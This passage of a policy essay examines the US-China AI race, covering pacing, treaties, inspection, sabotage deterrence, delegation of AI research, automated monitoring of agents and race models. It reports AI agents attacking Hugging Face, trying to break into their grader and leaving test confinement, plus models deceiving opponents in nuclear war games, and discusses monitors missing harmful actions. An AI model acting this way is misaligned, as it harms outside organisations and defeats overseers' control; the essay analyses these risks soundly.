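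The reply shows that a country shouldn't stop alone and hope its rival will follow. If the rival is certain to race, and a shared race is better than domination, the country should race too. But supporters of racing still have to show that the rival would race whatever the country did. They also have to show that one side's restraint would do little to reduce the danger, even though a rival with nobody close behind has less reason to skip safety checks.

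A country that declines to race can still defend itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning, partly by preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Such defences would make refraining less harmful when a rival races. In the revised table, that outcome has a value of 0. If defences raised the value above 1, racing would no longer be the best response to a rival that raced.

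## The case for slowing down from a lead or together

A government that fears both conquest by a rival and hasty development has options besides racing at full speed and stopping alone. It could get ahead and use that lead to work on safety, agree with its rivals that everyone will slow down, or threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. Supporters of these policies mostly accept that an unrestrained race is dangerous and that stopping alone is unwise, but they disagree about what would make a rival hold back.

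### Spending a lead

Aschenbrenner hoped that a country far enough ahead would have time to stop and investigate a dangerous system. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that the leading companies begin slowing down immediately. Under this proposal, which he calls "pacing", companies would keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

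He gives two reasons for his change of mind. Since about the summer, AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress much faster. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had also attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

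Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so extra time is now worth much more. People who favour racing say that safety research needs advanced models. Amodei can agree and still want to slow down, because researchers now have such models. He believes that a year or two of extra alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

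But he would let developers in democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard explains in *The Race to What?* (2026). Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the Americans slow to three quarters of that speed, China catches up after 32 months, when the Americans have made 24 months' worth of progress. If they slow to half speed, China catches up after 16 months, when they have made eight months' worth. Either way, they gain eight extra months for safety, and they can't gain more without falling behind.

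David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, so Amodei's year or two would require either a longer lead or for China to slow down too. Amodei wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, protecting models better against theft, and stopping unauthorised "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

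In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should get ahead of China and then use its lead to put safety first. But a government that is eight months ahead can always say that a twelve-month lead would be safer and keep racing.

A national lead is also hard to use for slowing down because no single company holds it. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI, and both were eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, Anthropic could give up only one month before OpenAI passed it. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law makes some of these agreements risky, so he asks for government support. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments,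 testing, audits, and evaluators inside each company. The law would also limit the pace of progress and the use of AI to improve AI.

Until there is such a law, he relies partly on what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

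Some critics suspect a commercial motive. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing expected to value it at more than $2 trillion. It also cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. A limit on the rate of progress could protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limit, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

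### When a lead frightens the rival

A lead gives a country less time to slow down if it makes the rival hurry. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

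Even a rival that never attacks could spend more, steal more and test less. If fear made China advance a quarter faster in the example above, and the Americans still slowed to three quarters of their original speed, their eight-month lead would last 16 months instead of 32. The Americans would gain four extra months for safety, but the later Chinese systems would be built in more of a hurry and would probably be less safe.

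The New Indian Express applies KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute's mathematical model of a race between two countries to Amodei's plan. In "Subversion", one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If this is right, showing China evidence of the danger could help more than chip controls. The newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. But a follower with fewer chips may sprint more slowly even if it is just as eager, so the two measures could work together.

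Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself, because he warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey China. The passage Bauschard quotes doesn't support this criticism very well, because Amodei considers both possibilities in it. He writes that Chinese projects would risk misalignment, and that if they avoided it, China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. A lead protects less well against the first danger than against the second.

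### Agreeing to slow down

If both sides slowed down together, neither would fall behind the other, and the time they gained could be longer than anyone's lead. Proposals differ in how far they would slow development. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Calls for a pause are older than Amodei's essay. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When he sets out his goal, Amodei links to a separate open letter about pacing, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026.

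A moratorium, a complete halt to some kind of development, has two advantages over pacing. Its rules can be simpler, because inspectors who find a new training run above a certain size don't have to decide whether it was too fast. It can also last until researchers solve a particular problem, whereas a slower pace helps only if they solve it in the time available. Aguirre's cap on computing power would have the same advantage.

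In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he thinks its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a moratorium without China, but a much weaker one if China joins and complies. Any long halt would delay the benefits, whoever joins. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can learn to build AGI safely while they are still building it, and whether each country could tell if the other was cheating.

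How good inspection has to be depends on what a cheat could win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs give each side 3 if both refrain, 4 to a side that races alone, and 1 to each if both race. Suppose a country that breaks an agreement gets 4 if it succeeds in secret, but that with probability *d* its rival finds out in time and races too, leaving it with 1. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*,

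which is less than 3 if *d* is above one third. But if sole possession of AGI were worth 20 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 20 − 19*d*, and inspectors would need about a 90% chance of catching it in time. A belief that the winner takes everything therefore makes an agreement much harder to enforce, as Aschenbrenner argued. The New Indian Express makes the same point about Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, and about Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

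### What inspectors could check

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to limit, because advanced chips are physical objects and large numbers of them need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, and adding location-tracking features to chips. Their main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states, but inspectors could use the same records to check whether countries are complying with a treaty.

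A country could still cheat with chips it smuggled, made in secret or bought before the inventories began. It could also rent chips abroad, which a treaty that counted only the chips inside each country would miss. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

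A limit on training runs would let countries keep their chips for other work, but it is harder to check. Suppose a treaty allowed no run above 10²⁶ calculations. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and working at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit in about 29 days. Inspectors who knew the number of chips could work out that the site was able to break the treaty within a month, but not whether it had, because the chips could have been used to answer customers' questions instead. A cheat could also divide the run among several sites. Inspectors would need records of how the chips had been used, and some way to detect false ones.

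The limit would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, after three years a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would produce a model as capable as one that needed eight times as many when the treaty began. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

Automated AI research is the hardest of these to limit from outside, though it may matter most, since an intelligence explosion would depend on it. Amodei suggests a "speed limit" on it, modelled on the SALT agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nothing can measure a rate of self-improvement from a distance. It compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under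 water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from far away. An AI treaty on this model would cover chips and leave out automated research.

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies. They would work for an independent organisation such as METR but have much the same access as a company's own employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. They could, for example, count how many experiments AI systems started without a person's approval. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with such evaluators.

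This could work well between American companies under one government. Between the United States and China, each country would have to let foreigners, or people foreigners trusted, watch its most valuable research. An evaluator who sees enough to confirm that a company is obeying a speed limit may also see enough to help its competitors go faster. Anthropic cited this danger when it redacted METR's findings. Evaluators from neutral countries who reported only whether a rule had been broken would reduce this problem, but they still couldn't inspect a laboratory that a government had kept secret from them.

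### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments are a long way from any such inspections. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that they held no further formal discussion of AI risks before Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed that agreement in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

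The two sides began with different ideas of what the talks were for. According to AI Safety in China, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", such as terrorists, a goal that would not slow either country's own developers. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, which leaves room for a broader agreement.

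In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. After Trump and Xi's summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be very useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station on their own, Chinese leaders would need to learn quickly that no American official had ordered an attack.

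Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, to ensure that it "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that day.

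Back at the White House on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

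Bessent told CNBC the same day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither this agreement nor the guardrails. "Involved" could also mean only that a lieutenant has five seconds to veto a strike. Neither country could easily check whether the other kept the promise, since a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or an AI chose its target.

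None of these statements limits chips, training runs or automated research. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Amodei recommends much the same approach, asking the United States to coordinate with China and keep its export controls. Chinese officials have a reason to object, because a treaty that froze both countries where they were would leave China behind. But if the treaty let China catch up first, the United States would lose the lead that makes many Americans feel safe enough to negotiate.

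The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This doesn't rule out an agreement. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes an unofficial American and Chinese exchange on military AI as based on mutual interest without mutual trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

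### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries could restrain one another without trust or a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rivals would act before the project was finished rather than retaliate after an attack.

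Rivals have two motives to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. If the state loses control of its AI, they are in danger along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. They could start with secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, destroy data centres. A state that expects this has much less reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that it already exists among the major powers.

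The threat of sabotage deters a state only if it makes racing a worse bet than restraint. Suppose again that racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, and that a sabotaged project leaves its owner with 1. The state should then hold back if the chance of being stopped is above one third. If a rival has a 70% chance of detecting the project, a 70% chance of then deciding to attack and a 60% chance of succeeding if it does, the chance of being stopped is only about 29%, so the state should go ahead. If dominance is worth 20, the chance of being stopped would have to be about 90% to deter the state, as with cheating on a treaty.

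Detection is difficult for the same reasons as inspection. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show that the researchers inside have discovered a much better way to train models. A rival might also learn of an intelligence explosion only after it had gone too far to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to other countries, which would help. But they also want developers to protect their models more strictly against theft, and it would take some skill to show a rival what a project was doing without making its models easier to steal.

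Another objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves from one model to the next, and the same model may design both medicines and missiles. Suppose China threatened to attack any project in which AI did more than 90% of the research. An American company could report 85% by its own definition of research, and both governments might sincerely believe they were right. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would escalate, so that a project's owners know what to expect. They call setting these thresholds a "wicked problem", one with ambiguous requirements and no final solution.

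Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues would place AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is sensible, but the same data centres might run a country's banks and hospitals, so losing them would also harm people far away. Secret cyberattacks are less likely to provoke retaliation, but they may also fail to deter, because developers may mistake sabotage for a software bug and restart the training run. In a period of high tension, they could also mistake a real bug for a Chinese attack.

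The historical record is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as evidence that governments contemplate such attacks when they fear a shift in power. But the United States didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The threat of attack would not deter a state building superintelligence if that state expected the same restraint from its rivals.

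Deterrence also conflicts with the plan to build a lead and use it to slow down, because a larger lead gives rivals more reason to attack, as Katzke and Futerman pointed out. The leading country could harden its data centres or move them underground, but they might take this as a sign that it was preparing to seize dominance.

Deterrence fits better with an agreement, because sabotage could be used to punish a country that broke it. Both also require each side to see what the other is building. If the United States and China let each other see enough of their data centres to make MAIM stable, they would already have much of the access that treaty inspectors need.

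## How much has been handed over so far, and how it has gone

Anyone enforcing a treaty on automated AI research would first want to know how much of that research AI already does. Anthropic has begun publishing an estimate for its own laboratory. AI developers use their own products heavily, so their experience is the best evidence of what happens when people delegate a lot of difficult work to AI. There is much less evidence about delegating decisions on benefits, interest rates or war.

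### AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that, by Anthropic's own count, its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

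"Leading" is level 4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human involved). Suppose a new model has become worse at arithmetic. At level 3, an engineer closely directs the investigation while Claude does large parts of it, such as writing the code for each experiment she chooses. At level 4, she asks Claude to find the cause, and it does most of the job while she supervises. At level 5, Claude would notice the problem itself, fix it and put the new version into use. Anthropic placed more than 90% of its work at level 3 or above and none at level 5, so Claude was working under close direction in roughly two thirds of that work.

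Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company sampled a fifth of its activity each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* ("Anthropic opens up its data"). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by bias alone. But Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks without ever making important decisions such as which model to build next or whether to release it.

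People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to a figure OpenAI published and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A success rate alone would not show this. For example, if agents complete 80 out of 100 tasks but people intervene in 45 of those 80, the agents complete only 35 by themselves.

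Delegation seems to have made research faster. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, based partly on a broad index of ability. Scores for Anthropic's models on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

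Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may be overestimating, since people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Speeding up one part of a job also doesn't speed up the rest. If a piece of code takes ten hours to write and five to review, and AI makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes six hours instead of fifteen, which is only two and a half times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code had become the constraint by the middle of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

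METR has twice criticized what Anthropic told the public about automated research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the subject. The report cited a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed. The report also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR later reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

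Even good access didn't remove the uncertainty. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Who checks the agents

Supervision means less when AI agents produce too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now spend time on what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Anthropic's employees may have to stop reading everything because of the volume, whereas the buyers in the supermarket example stopped checking because they never found mistakes.

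Anthropic relies on software to do most of the checking of its AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person.

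The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitor misses a lot. If all 21,000 blocks were correct, about 2,300 other harmful actions got through if the monitor catches 90% of them, and another 21,000 did if it catches half. A company can estimate the catch rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops.

Nobody could read a billion decisions, so the realistic alternative to automated monitoring is to use fewer agents. Automated monitoring seems reasonable for work that a company can easily undo, such as an experiment on a copy of some code. But if the monitor has the same blind spot as the agents, it will approve the mistakes they are most likely to make.

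AI also does some of Anthropic's safety research. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety, compared with about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

The people who could do that checking may also become scarcer. Wilmers and colleagues found that a smaller share of Anthropic's openings were for junior technical staff, and that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical knowledge. Those qualities suit a supervisor, but a company that hires few beginners now may be short of experts to promote in ten years.

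### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, several Anthropic and OpenAI models reportedly exceeded their authority by leaving the closed environments meant to confine them and intruding on outside websites and platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves*.

The most serious known case was the attack on Hugging Face that helped to change Amodei's mind about slowing down. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point. But according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they had probably been responsible.

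Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

We can't tell from these incidents how often an agent in an ordinary office would exceed its authority. They happened during tests of hacking ability, where developers wanted the agents to break into something and the agents broke into the wrong target. But developers have the most reason to confine their agents carefully during such tests. It is also worrying that hundreds of agents joined in, because copies of one model may all favor the same bad idea, without some of the resistance that an employee's bad idea usually meets from colleagues.

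The developers did recover control. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. OpenAI could therefore still withdraw authority once it knew it had to.

It may be getting harder to find out what a model is about to do in time to stop it. One of the main ways to find out is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If an agent writes that it plans to use a password it found by accident, a monitor can intervene before it logs in. If the monitor can't understand the reasoning, it has to infer the plan from the login itself. Developers still mostly can't explain why their models behave as they do, or predict how they will behave in untested situations.

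### Military decisions in simulation

No government is known to have let a language model decide whether to go to war, so researchers study such decisions in games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

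Those models are now very old. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer ones play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A model could announce one intention and then do something else. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model chose to surrender or give way completely, even when losing badly.

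Despite Payne's earlier doubts about AI's grasp of other people, the models in his games reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them, so a lack of strategic skill doesn't explain the escalation very well. Time pressure mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. An official who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

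Neither experiment shows that AI would handle a real crisis worse than people do. People also behave more recklessly in games than they would in office, because nobody dies. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the discussion.

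Games have other weaknesses as evidence. A model may recognise that it is in a game and play to win. The designers choose the available actions and the penalty for each, and a model may be more likely to use nuclear weapons if it is offered many kinds of nuclear strike. The 95% figure also comes from 21 games that Payne designed to be tense, so it isn't the chance that a model advising a real president would recommend a nuclear attack.

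But a few reckless games in a simulation are enough to show that a model is not reliably cautious. Simulations can also show what changes its behaviour, such as a deadline. These are good reasons to test a model under many conditions before a government uses it, even just for advice.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. The promise Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit covers military decisions more broadly.

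The 2022 wording is stronger in one important way, because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Suppose an AI system alone concludes that 200 missiles are coming, and the president then has eight minutes to decide whether to launch. A person controls that decision, as Biden and Xi wanted, but the system has largely determined what she will decide. The 2022 promise by America, Britain and France would require people to be involved in the warning as well.

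These are all political commitments, and none provides for inspection. Governments have a strong reason to keep them, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But a weaker state might be tempted by something like the Soviet "dead hand".

### Do organisations delegate because their rivals do?

The argument that competition erodes human authority predicts that organisations will hand over decisions because others have. Delegation is growing. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's interface for businesses and developers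 involved automating work, often by delegating a complete task.

But these figures don't show why companies adopt AI. A company might adopt it because a rival did, or because it works. Adoption could have grown just as much from the benefits alone, without pressure from rivals.

*Unmitigated?* examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, and almost none acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. These omissions are weak evidence against competitive pressure, because a board that had cut safety checks to keep up with a rival would have little reason to tell its shareholders. The sample also excluded several of the most advanced AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock market.

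A better test would start with companies that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a new foreign owner's insistence. If their local rivals then adopted AI faster than similar companies elsewhere and reduced human review, competition would be the likely cause. Until someone does such a study, the claim that companies hand over decisions because their rivals have done so is plausible but largely untested outside AI development.

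### What experts expect

Experts take both competition and the loss of human authority seriously, but they worry more about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Each expert estimated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

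The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The estimate fell to about 7% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. This was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts don't seem to think racing is beyond anyone's control.

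The experts did not rank loss of human agency among the five most severe risks, but they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything experts care about. They also warn that security disasters may be easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social changes. Experts could therefore underrate passive loss of control, which might cause harm mostly after 2030 and without any single event that looks like a disaster.

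The survey's definition of "catastrophe" was fairly broad. It included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. A 5% chance of that is very different from a 5% chance that people permanently lose control of their future.

The estimates may also be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But the experts answered before the incidents of 2026, which might have made them more worried.

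### How far down the scale the evidence reaches

Epoch AI's automation levels describe who does the work, but not who makes the final decision, as the five steps in the central bank example do. The 26% of research that Claude leads could therefore include both proposals that an engineer examines carefully and fixes that nobody really reviews because the engineer has forty reports to read in a morning.

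Anthropic's agents already take individual actions without giving a person the chance to veto each one. Each action takes effect within seconds unless software blocks it, and people see only a tiny fraction of the actions afterwards. People still set the priorities and can shut the agents down, so Anthropic has delegated a great many small decisions but not its research as a whole.

Most of this work is software development, where a team can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version. An appeals office can't give someone back the fourteen months she spent without her benefit, so success with code is limited evidence for delegating her case. The nuclear games simulate irreversible decisions, but they measure what models do when nothing is at stake.

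There is little evidence about the last step, at which nobody can withdraw the authority in practice. OpenAI could still pause its training in the summer of 2026, but that doesn't show whether a company could do so after relying on its agents for ten years. Anthropic's index covers only six months, too short a period to answer that question.

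## Does competition make developers take more risks?

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely in 2026 when their agents broke into other organisations' computers. Haste may have been to blame, but people without competitors are careless too. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, for example, belonged to a state with no rival electricity company. Measuring what competition adds would require watching a developer build the same AI model twice, once with a rival and once without. Because that is impossible, most research on the question uses mathematical models of what developers would do if each consistently pursued its own interests.

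### A race in which teams choose their own safety

The payoff tables in earlier sections give each side only two choices, to race or to refrain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose how many precautions to take.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

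Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, for a score of 0.2. Another has a capability of only 0.6 but chooses a safety level of 0.3, and wins with a score of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

The value of µ reflects how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, the least able team possible can match the most able by dropping every precaution, but it can't if µ is 2.

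Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can hate its rival and still have a low *e* if it considers a disaster much worse than losing. For example, if losing is 10 units worse than winning and extinction is 100 units worse than winning, *e* is 0.1.

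Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams choose the same safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the project succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The expected gain is *ε* × *se*/µ.
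- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own safety, so the gain and the loss must be equal. That gives *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is below *en*, and zero otherwise.

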